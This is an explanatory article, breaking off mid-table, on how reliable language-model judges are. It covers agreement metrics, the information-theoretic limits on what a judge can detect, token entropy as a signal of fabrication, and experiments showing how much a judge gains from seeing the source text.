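# How Reliable Are Language Models as Judges of Other Models' Outputs?

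## What is a language-model judge, and what does it see?

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program that reads text and writes text in reply) that assesses the output of another model, called the evaluated model. It reads a task and the evaluated model's output, and it returns a verdict: correct or incorrect, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Developers took up such judges because a few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice test but not an essay or a piece of medical advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

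We can treat a judge as a function that takes an observation and returns a verdict. The observation is everything the judge receives about one case: the evaluated model's input, its output, and any material that someone adds. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), the function takes four arguments (the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item under evaluation and an optional reference) and can return an explanation and suggestions for improvement along with the verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses the case that is easiest to analyse, in which the judge receives one answer and returns either "correct" or "incorrect". The correct label, meaning the verdict that counts as the truth for the case, comes from a separate source: an answer key, a program or human experts.

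Describing a judge as a function is an idealisation, since language models choose their words with some randomness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, set that randomness to zero, ran 16 judges several times on the same items, and still found an average test–retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself) of 0.943, where a true function would score 1. Even so, a verdict can depend only on the observation, what the judge retains from its own training, and chance. It cannot depend on the evaluated model's internal probabilities, or on the other answers that model might have given, unless someone puts them into the prompt.

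### The three usual forms

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms of judging and printed the prompts for them, so one can simply read off what the judge receives.

In single-answer grading, the prompt contains a user's question, one answer, and instructions to consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must give a brief explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt includes no solution or document to check the answer against, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to assess accuracy.

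In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the question and two answers, labelled A and B, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. A direct comparison can reveal differences too small to change a ten-point rating. It also requires more judgments, because ten models make 45 pairs for every question, while single-answer grading needs only ten ratings. The verdict is relative, so A can be better than B while both are wrong. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the puzzle asks whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Both assistants answered "false", and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the one with the clearer explanation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore estimates two separate quantities, a win rate for comparisons and an accuracy for grades. One cannot safely be converted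 into the other. A judge may rate one answer 5 and another 4 and then prefer the lower-rated answer when it compares them directly, as Li and colleagues point out, and it may even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives a reference answer, which is known or believed to be correct, and is instructed to start by comparing the output with it. Zheng and colleagues use references both with single answers and with pairs, so this is better understood as adding to what the judge sees than as an alternative to the other two forms. The judge now decides whether an answer agrees with another text instead of whether it is right, so any mistake in the reference carries over into the verdict. The judge can also be given a list of criteria or a source (the material that the output was supposed to respect), or be allowed to gather evidence with tools.

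In 2026, judges are used in several settings where their mistakes have consequences. They score benchmarks and monitor deployed systems. Most pipelines of this kind either take the verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Judges also supply rewards for training. In an experiment in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checks a much smaller model's responses against a list of criteria, and the smaller model learns from the result. A slight but systematic scoring error matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns reward, whether or not the response deserved it. In safety evaluations, judges count how often a model violates a policy or refuses a harmless request. Such counts feed into decisions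 about releasing a model, according to *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) by Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of whom are at Meta.

### A judge with 80% agreement

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 80 of its answers are correct according to the answer key. A judge that can't see the key passes 72 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 incorrect ones.

The judge's true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it passes, here 72/80 = 0.9. Its true negative rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 8/20 = 0.4. The judge passes 72 + 12 = 84 of the 100 answers, so its pass rate is 4 points higher than the model's true accuracy of 80%. This difference, the judge's average score for a model minus the model's true average score, is the judge bias. The judge's verdict matches the correct label for 72 correct answers and 8 incorrect ones, so the agreement rate is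 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects that last figure for chance agreement. If the judge still passed 84% of answers but chose them at random, its verdict and the answer key would both be "correct" in 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of cases and both be "incorrect" in 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2%, so they would agree 70.4% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.32. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

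Now compare a judge that passes everything, without reading a word.

| Measure | Judge of the example | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 1 |
| True negative rate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 84% | 100% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge bias | +4 points | +20 points |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0 |

The agreement rates are identical, so 80% agreement is weak evidence that this judge is good. It mostly reflects that 80% of the answers were correct. Repeating the test would not identify the useless judge either, because it gives the same verdicts every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes a distinction from the social sciences: reliability is getting the same result again, and validity is measuring the right thing. According to the paper, research on judges has paid more attention to reliability. The verdicts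 of the judge in the example do carry a little information. A pass raises the probability that an answer is correct from 80% to 72/84, about 86%. A rejection lowers it to 8/16, so half of the rejected answers are correct.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate). Their overall accuracy still looked excellent because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also had the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. The study covers one task and models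 from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer judges, but a set of mostly valid cases can hide the same weakness in any model.

Plain accuracy can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. The first catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score 91.7%. They recommend Youden's J instead, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. It is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second.

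J has a concrete meaning when one compares models. A pass rate is made up of correct answers that the judge rightly passes and incorrect answers that it wrongly passes:

pass rate = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − true negative rate)

The judge in the example has a J of 0.3. By the formula, it would pass 75% of the answers from a model with 50% accuracy and 84% from a model with 80% accuracy. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 9, which is J times the gap. The judge's bias depends on the model's accuracy, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. The bias is +25 points for the weaker model and +4 for the stronger, reaches zero at an accuracy of about 86%, and turns negative above that, as Lee and colleagues show in general. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at judging both models. But when Fiedler measured J for the judge Mistral Large on biology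 questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, hardly distinguishable from guessing, for another's.

Norman and colleagues want kappa to be the headline figure, but Collot and colleagues object that it also shifts with the mix of cases. The running example supports their objection. When the same judge grades a set in which 95% of answers are correct, its agreement rate rises to 87.5% and kappa falls to 0.19, while J stays at 0.3.

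A published gap between agreement and kappa can reflect more than chance agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges. On RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.88, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B reached 83% and 0.62. On MT-Bench, the open-ended questions of Zheng and colleagues, agreement was about 85% but kappa was only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement of roughly one third, but 85% agreement with that level of chance agreement would still give a kappa near 0.78. More likely, most of the gap arises because their agreement figure leaves out the cases that humans called a tie, while their kappa includes them. Even without such complications, an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of correct labels behind it, and this includes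 the median of 83% agreement with experts that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found across 13 studies.

A judge that assigns scores can also set them consistently too high or too low. If it gives every essay one point less than the experts do, it ranks the essays perfectly but has a bias of −1. High agreement can conceal this offset from human scores, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports it.

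### Correctness and two kinds of confidence

The discussion so far has been about whether an output is correct. People easily confuse this with whether the evaluated model's confidence is calibrated, or whether the judge's is. The answer key settles whether a single answer is correct, while calibration is a property of a collection of answers. Among answers given with confidence p, a share p should be correct. Suppose the evaluated model in the example assigns 80% confidence to each of its 100 answers, and the judge assigns 95% confidence to each of its verdicts. The evaluated model is calibrated, because 80 of its answers are correct. The judge's calibration depends on how often its verdicts are right. Since that is also 80 times in 100, the judge is overconfident by 15 points on the same answers.

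A single answer cannot show whether a model is well calibrated. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence is not evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated model would get about one in five such answers wrong.

Calibration is also easy to confuse with discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). Random ranking would achieve 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the standard example of calibration without discrimination, a model that states 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is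 perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, a model might give six correct answers at 99% confidence and four incorrect ones at 90%. Every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1, but the answers at 90% are all wrong. Medical risk models can show the same pattern when they rank patients correctly by risk but overestimate everyone's risk.

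Poor discrimination is a more serious defect than poor calibration. If a model reports 90% confidence when it is wrong, enough labelled cases would show that its 90% should be read as "wrong". This repair can't work for the model that always reports 60%, because its right and wrong answers get the same score. Evidence collected by Yona and colleagues suggests that discrimination is also where current models fall short, with AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

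The distinction applies to verdicts as well as to stated confidence. The judge in the running example has an AUROC of 0.65 if "pass" is treated as a high score and "reject" as a low one, with ties counted as half. Its pass rate of 84% is still close to the true rate of 80%, because the 8 correct answers it rejects offset most of the 12 incorrect ones it passes.

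## When are right and wrong answers indistinguishable to any judge?

The judge in the running example passed 12 of the 20 incorrect answers. A more capable model might have caught some of them. Others may have looked exactly like correct answers to anyone who read the same text, and no judge could reject those without also rejecting correct ones.

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. One passage gave a range starting at $100 to $300 per square foot, so human annotators marked the reply as an error. The same reply would have been right if none of the passages had mentioned the cost, and a judge that sees only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. Kumar and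 colleagues ran such a judge three times, and it found nothing wrong. It flagged the reply when it could also read the passages.

Suppose a correct case and an incorrect case produce the same observation, and the judge passes that observation with probability t. On this pair, its true positive rate is t and its true negative rate is 1 − t, so Youden's J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) is zero for every value of t. A lenient judge and a strict one make different mistakes, but neither can tell the cases apart, and nor can a judge that chooses at random.

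A judge doesn't have to see everything, though. Kumar and colleagues point out that two situations can safely look alike to a judge if every possible output deserves the same verdict in both. For example, to assess the reply about the second floor, a judge has to know whether a passage states a cost, but not which website it came from.

### Processing cannot add information

A larger judge, a longer chain of reasoning and a more careful rubric all work on the observation after it has arrived. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what they can achieve. Let C be the correct label, O the observation and V the verdict. If correctness can influence the verdict only through the observation, the three form a chain C → O → V, and

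I(C; V) ≤ I(C; O).

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A verdict can't carry more information about correctness than the observation does, whether the processing is deterministic or random. It carries the same amount only when it retains everything in the observation that bears on correctness.

In the running example, where 80% of answers are correct, the initial uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is 0.72 bits. Learning the judge's verdict reduces it by about 0.065 bits on average. The observation must therefore carry at least that much information about correctness, but it may carry much more, so a weak judge doesn't prove that the observation is uninformative. For example, a mathematical proof may contain all the information needed to assess it, but a judge may still fail to assess it because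 it can't do the necessary computation.

### The highest balanced accuracy any judge can reach

Bits are hard to translate into error rates, but a second measure, the total variation distance, translates directly. It compares the distribution of observations among correct cases with the distribution among incorrect cases. The distance, written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

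A judge that doesn't randomise passes some set of observations and rejects the rest. Its J is the probability of that set among correct cases minus its probability among incorrect ones, which by definition can't exceed δ. A judge reaches δ by passing exactly those observations that are more common among correct cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, equals (1 + J)/2, and so

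highest possible balanced accuracy = 1/2 + δ/2.

*Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) contains a derivation, and *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the matching formula for the lowest error rate, 1/2 − δ/2, as a folklore result.

Suppose that every answer in the running example looks to the judge like one of three kinds:

| What the judge sees | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers | Difference |
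|---|---|---|---|
| No visible fault | 0.70 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Clumsy wording | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Apparent contradiction | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The positive differences add up to δ = 0.30, so no judge can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The best judge passes the first two kinds and rejects the third, which gives it a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.4. The judge in the running example has the same rates, so if the observations had this form, paying for a better model would not improve its balanced accuracy.

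Plain accuracy is also limited by the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve (*Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, 2025). Among the 100 answers, 56 correct and 9 incorrect ones show no fault, 16 correct and 3 incorrect ones have clumsy wording, and 8 correct and 8 incorrect ones seem to contradict themselves. Even the best judge gets the less common kind in each group wrong, or one of the two kinds when they are tied, which makes 9 + 3 + 8 = 20 errors. Its agreement rate is therefore 80%, the same as that of a judge that passes every answer.

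### What the judge already knows

A judge can reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without any source, because it learned the capital in training. To a reader who knew no geography, the sentence would look just like a correct one. The calculation above took the position of such a reader. If K stands for what the judge knows, the limit becomes

I(C; V) ≤ I(C; O, K) = I(C; O) + I(C; K | O),

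where the last term is the information that the judge's knowledge adds to what it sees. A judge that knew every public fact could settle most factual questions from the question and the answer alone. It would still be helpless when correctness depended on something particular to the case, such as a retrieved passage, a private file or an instruction that it never received.

Suppose the judge in the example knows the true answer to half of the questions and relies on the three kinds of appearance for the rest. The distance δ rises from 0.30 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65, and the highest balanced accuracy it can reach rises from 0.65 to 0.825. To reach 0.95, the judge would have to know the answers to about 86% of the questions. This assumes the judge's knowledge is unrelated to the evaluated model's mistakes. If both models lack the same facts, the judge will recognise few of the wrong answers.

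A judge's knowledge can also mislead it, and Kumar and colleagues call such knowledge a partial and unreliable channel. Its value depends partly on how the judge acquired it. In the formal framework of *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a detector trained only on correct statements typically can't learn to detect false ones, but one also trained on labelled false statements can. Intuitively, a statement missing from the first detector's training data may be false or merely new.

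The highest possible score depends on what the judge knows, so a measured score doesn't reveal that maximum. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on claims whose source documents were hidden. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 0.565 to 0.587. Kumar and colleagues warn that a plateau across three models doesn't prove that 0.587 is the limit for judging without the source. By the formula, that score shows only that δ, with the judge's knowledge included, is at least about 0.17.

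### Mason and Anand's impossibility results

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply the argument to fabricated answers. They call the person or program that assesses a system's output the supervisor. An observation model is a function from everything inside the system (retrieved documents, tool results, intermediate reasoning) to what the supervisor receives. Under the text-only observation model, the supervisor receives only the final response. Their results don't cover an interface that also returns the probabilities the language model assigned to its words.

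The paper's example is the query "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Dr. Yamamoto exists and published the study, so an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B, Dr. Yamamoto does not exist, so an honest model abstains.

The first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the query. Mason and Anand call it honest with margin ε if it gives the correct response with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when there isn't. The model receives the same query in both worlds, so its response probabilities are the same in both. With ε = 0.1, honesty in both worlds would require a probability of at least 0.9 for the conclusion and at least 0.9 for abstaining, a total of at least 1.8. In general, the total is at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such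 model can be honest in both worlds.

The proof is sound, but it is about the model that answers, not a judge. It also doesn't prevent a model from being honest in the actual world, where Dr. Yamamoto either exists or doesn't, and where the training data may have contained the answer. Mason and Anand add that the result holds even if the system retrieves documents, as long as it outputs only text. This doesn't follow, because the proof needs identical response probabilities in the two worlds, and a model that looks up the researcher can answer in one and abstain in the other. They accept this in their next step, which begins with a model that reads retrieved documents.

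That step introduces a supervisor that can do only a limited amount of checking. If it can verify a response within that limit, it sees the query, the response and the result of the check. Otherwise it sees only the query and the response. Suppose a plausible claim about the Yamamoto study would take too much work to check in either world. The supervisor then observes the same thing in both worlds and gives the same rewards, so in Mason and Anand's model the expected changes to the answering model's parameters are also the same. They conclude that training can't teach the model to make the claim in world A and abstain in world B.

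For judges, the important part of this theorem is its assumption that the two observations are identical. No judge can tell identical observations apart, as the basic argument already established. The theorem's extension of this result to training is less secure. Mason and Anand checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but only up to the result that the parameter changes are identical. They argue informally from there that learning fails. Their argument considers one response in isolation, whereas a real model trains on many. The model could learn from questions that are easy to check to abstain whenever its documents don't mention the person, and then do the same on questions that are impractical to check.

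How often a check exceeds the budget is an empirical question. Mason and Anand expect it to happen often with long responses, because a checker has to examine both the claims and the links between them. The number of possible links grows faster than the number of claims, and ten claims already form 45 pairs.

They then consider a stack of judges. The first reads the response and issues a judgment, the second reads only that judgment, and so on. Each judge's observation is a function of the previous judge's, so two cases that look the same to the first judge look the same to all the others. This is the data-processing inequality applied once per layer. The lemma doesn't cover a second judge that goes back to the original response, as Mason and Anand point out, or a system that passes retrieval records from one layer to the next. It also doesn't cover a panel whose members all read the same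 response. Such a panel is still limited by the text and its members' combined knowledge, but one member may know a fact that another lacks.

### How much does text reveal about fabrication?

Mason and Anand's measurements show that text carries some signal of whether a model has real knowledge or is fabricating, although they write that it carries "no reliable signal". Fabrications tend to be longer, and response length alone reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.63. An AUC that high requires a total variation distance of at least 0.14 between the distributions of fabricated and genuine text, so the two cannot be identical. Combining several features of the text raised the AUC, but never above 0.70.

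They also asked models how confident they were and found that stated confidence tended to be higher for fabrications than for true answers (AUC 0.28 to 0.36). They present this as a failure of the text channel, but a judge that treated high confidence as a sign of fabrication would have achieved an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. Their better argument is that training can change how long or how confident a response is without making it more accurate, so a judge that relies on such cues may fail on the next model.

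The two theorems therefore apply to particular pairs of cases that look alike. They don't show that most right and wrong answers form such pairs.

### Token entropy as an additional observation

If the text is insufficient, one remedy is to let the judge see more of what happened inside the evaluated model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is

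H = −Σ p log p.

It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens remain plausible. Mason and Anand propose exporting it with the response. In their implementation, this added about 2.4% to the cost of running the model.

The test used 200 questions. Half had known answers, and 20 of these were about true but implausible facts, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. The other half had no known answers and asked about invented people, papers and historical events, fabricated citations, and private or future matters. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) each answered every question, giving 800 responses. Token entropy had a pooled AUC of 0.757.

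Next they simulated a limit on how many responses could be checked. They used a signal to rank the responses by suspicion, fully checked the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30%, and replaced any fabrication they found with an abstention. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were correct. The table's rows for random and perfect selection are calculated by assuming that a check always repairs a wrong response.

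| Method of selecting responses to check | Accuracy with 10% checked | With 20% checked | With 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy and citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfect (calculated) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Entropy beats length by 2.5 to 3.9 points. Under the same assumption, with a 10% budget, about 59% of the responses selected by entropy were wrong, compared with 34% for length and 24% for random selection.

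The text-based method only counts words and has no model check the response against what it learned in training, so the comparison is less informative about language-model judges than it looks. According to the description of the method, the AUC figure measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not right answers from wrong ones. The entropies of different models were also strongly correlated across questions (a rank correlation of 0.762), which Mason and Anand take as a sign that entropy depends more on the question than on the model. Entropy can therefore help a system recognise questions likely to produce fabricated answers, but these results are weaker evidence that it would reveal a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

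Even the direction of the effect is unclear. One plot of example responses shows low entropy for a known fact and high entropy for a plausible fabrication, but according to the caption of another, fabricated responses have lower entropy. An AUC of 0.757 can't show which is right unless we know whether the authors treated high or low entropy as the sign of fabrication.

Mason and Anand report that the relationship between entropy and error reverses for citations. Models produced invented citations with low entropy, since a plausible name and year are easy to generate, and real ones with higher entropy, since the details are specific. A judge that treats high entropy as a sign of error would therefore suspect the real citations first. Mason and Anand add a lookup that checks whether a cited work exists. Entropy combined with the lookup performs slightly worse than entropy alone at the smallest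 of three budgets and better at the other two.

The ground-truth labels are uncertain too. An initial program that searched responses for the expected words was right only 68.8% of the time. The final procedure used exact matching where possible and otherwise asked Qwen3 4B, one of the four evaluated models, to classify the response. Its prompt depended on whether the question was answerable, so this judge had information that the text-only supervisor lacks. Mason himself then reviewed 80 responses without seeing the labels and agreed with 75 of the labels (93.8%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. An independent reviewer would have been better, especially because the rate of labelling errors is probably larger than the gap between entropy and length.

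On five further models, some of them much larger, entropy estimated from the five most probable tokens gave AUC values from 0.65 to 0.88. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether token probabilities reveal hallucinated answers in newer models. Its simplest score adds average token entropy to the variation in confidence across ten responses to the same question. For GPT-5.4, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.560 on summaries of financial texts to 0.812 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques. These figures reflect only the variation in confidence, because GPT-5.4's interface returned one candidate per token, which sets the entropy term to zero. In a separate comparison on finance and law questions, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised the score's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721, as one would expect if the alternatives carried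 additional information.

Length was informative in this study as well, but mainly on SQuAD, a reading test whose correct answers are short extracts from a passage. Pawar and colleagues suspect that the task's format explains this. None of their 13 methods was best in every case, and the differences between the leading methods are uncertain because each dataset had at most 200 examples.

They also found errors that neither repeated sampling nor token probabilities expose. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled responses had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, so asking again revealed no disagreement. Among these questions, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the median question answered without a hallucination. A judge that relied on both signals would have found these errors more convincing than a typical correct answer, and would need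 evidence from outside the evaluated model to catch them.

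## How much better does a judge become when it is shown more?

The simplest way to supply outside evidence is to put the source in the judge's prompt. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much this helps. They ran the same judge with the same instructions on the same outputs, with and without the source, so any difference larger than chance variation comes from the source. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated some of the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

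The study covers seven public datasets, including RAGTruth, which contains the reply about the cost of a second floor. The datasets have different kinds of source, so an uninformed judge (one that doesn't receive the source) lacked different information on each.

| Dataset | What the uninformed judge saw | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | An assistant's answer or summary | The retrieved passages or other source text |
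| FRANK | A news summary | The article |
| LLM-AggreFact | A claim | The document that should support it |
| HaluEval | An answer, a reply or a summary, with any question or earlier conversation | The supporting knowledge |
| WMT-MQM | A translation | The original sentence |
| IFEval | A response and a list of possible types of requirement | The user's instruction |
| GSM8K (feedback experiment only) | A worked solution | The arithmetic problem |

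On IFEval and GSM8K, the source is the task, so the uninformed judge had to look for faults without knowing what the user asked for. Most deployed judges see at least the user's request, so the other datasets better reflect how judges are used.

### What the source adds

Three judges assessed 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source documents. Their balanced accuracy was at most 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The lowest J with the documents was 0.55, compared with a highest J of 0.17 without them. The documents improved performance on all eleven collections in the dataset, while using a more expensive judge made almost no difference with or without them.

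RAGTruth sets a harder task. Human annotators had marked the exact words that were wrong in each answer, and the judge had to quote them. The score is F1, which combines the share of the quoted text that is wrong with the share of the wrong text that the judge quotes. Opus, the most capable of the three judges, scored 0.217 without the source, lower than the 0.336 Gemini scored with it. The more capable judge still did better when both had the source, with Opus scoring 0.476.

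Much of the improvement is a drop in false positives. In answers that contained no errors, judges without the source flagged 73–80% of the text, and judges with it flagged 25–57%. These rates are high partly because Kumar and colleagues ran each judge three times and counted a fault if any run reported it. They did this both with and without the source, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

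On RAGTruth, the source may help a judge find more errors, but this is less certain. In a larger sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 without the source and 514 with it when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error. Under a second rule, which gave credit whenever the judge quoted the marked words, Gemini found 95% without the source and 92% with it. This rule is generous to a judge that quotes nearly everything, but the disagreement means that the measured gain depends heavily on the matching method. IFEval avoids this problem because a program checks the requirements. On that benchmark, the judge caught 37.5% of violated requirements without the instruction and 77.9% with it.

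Checking the output more closely did not make up for the missing source. When Kumar and colleagues gave the uninformed judge a detector for contradictions within an answer, false complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Such a detector can miss errors because an answer can contradict its source and still be consistent with itself.

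The benefit varies by task. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's conversations and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents. When the judge was also shown the original English sentence, the share of errors it found fell by 7 points for translations into German and 11 points for translations into Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original sentence drew the judge's attention to differences in meaning, which it assesses less well in those languages. Even with a source in the prompt, the judge still has to find the relevant information and compare it correctly.

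### How much of the source does a judge need?

Long sources cost money to process, so it matters whether a judge needs all of the text. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers by giving a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors with these sentences, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received the source without those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled.

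How the source is presented also matters. Numbering its sentences and requiring a citation for every alleged fault reduced false complaints to 2.88, while recall fell by only half a point. But having the judge paraphrase the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy on HaluEval's summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the paraphrases were mostly faithful.

Irrelevant documents do little harm as long as the right one is present. When the true source was hidden among ten others, recall fell from 92.3% to 87.3%. Replacing the true source with one from another case was much worse. False complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, and recall also rose, from 61% to 76%. Recall probably rose because the judge complained about more of the text and some of its complaints landed on real errors by luck. Measuring only recall would therefore make the wrong document look helpful.

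A judge that is shown the source doesn't always have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also built a checker around a small model that only decides whether one text follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on HaluEval's summaries, where it flagged 92% of the correct summaries because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

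### When does a reference answer help?

Giving the judge a reference answer instead of a long source failed on FRANK, where every article comes with a summary written by a person. Developers may want to make this substitution because many already have a reference answer for each test question. The true negative rate for the reference alone is calculated from the other two figures.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
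|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.565 |
| Article | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.618 |

Showing the judge only the reference summary helped no more than showing it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed about three quarters of the article's benefit. Suppose an article reports both the number of people injured in a flood and the cost of the damage, but the reference mentions only the injuries. A sentence about the cost is then true but has no support in the reference, so a judge that relies on the reference will flag it. This would explain why the added errors are correct sentences that the judge rejects. Kumar and colleagues think the judge doesn't consult the article when it has both texts because comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier, but they did not test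 that explanation.

The result reverses on HaluEval's factual questions, which each have one correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw the supporting knowledge, 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead, and about 0.90 when it saw both. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic, since a correct short answer usually repeats the reference and is easy to pass. But the judge also caught more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the supporting knowledge (85%). A reference is good evidence when an answer that disagrees with it is wrong, which usually isn't the case for summaries.

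A judge may also supply a bad reference of its own. On the same factual questions, an uninformed judge scored 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question. The share of correct answers it flagged rose from 20% to 54%. Seeing the question may have led the judge to work out its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole effect.

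### What happens when a system acts on the judge's reports?

A judge's wrong verdict can distort a leaderboard score, and it can also ruin a good answer if the evaluated model revises its work in response. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 responses that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B had written to IFEval instructions. The instructions contained 1,664 requirements, such as length, format and keywords. Gemini listed the faults in each response, the original model revised it, and a program checked the requirements again. Because no judge graded the revisions, a mistaken judge could not make its own feedback look successful.

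The experiment compared the uninformed judge with an informed one, a bare request to revise, and a report from the checking program itself. It was then repeated on 300 HaluEval questions and 300 GSM8K problems.

| Feedback before the revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
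| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
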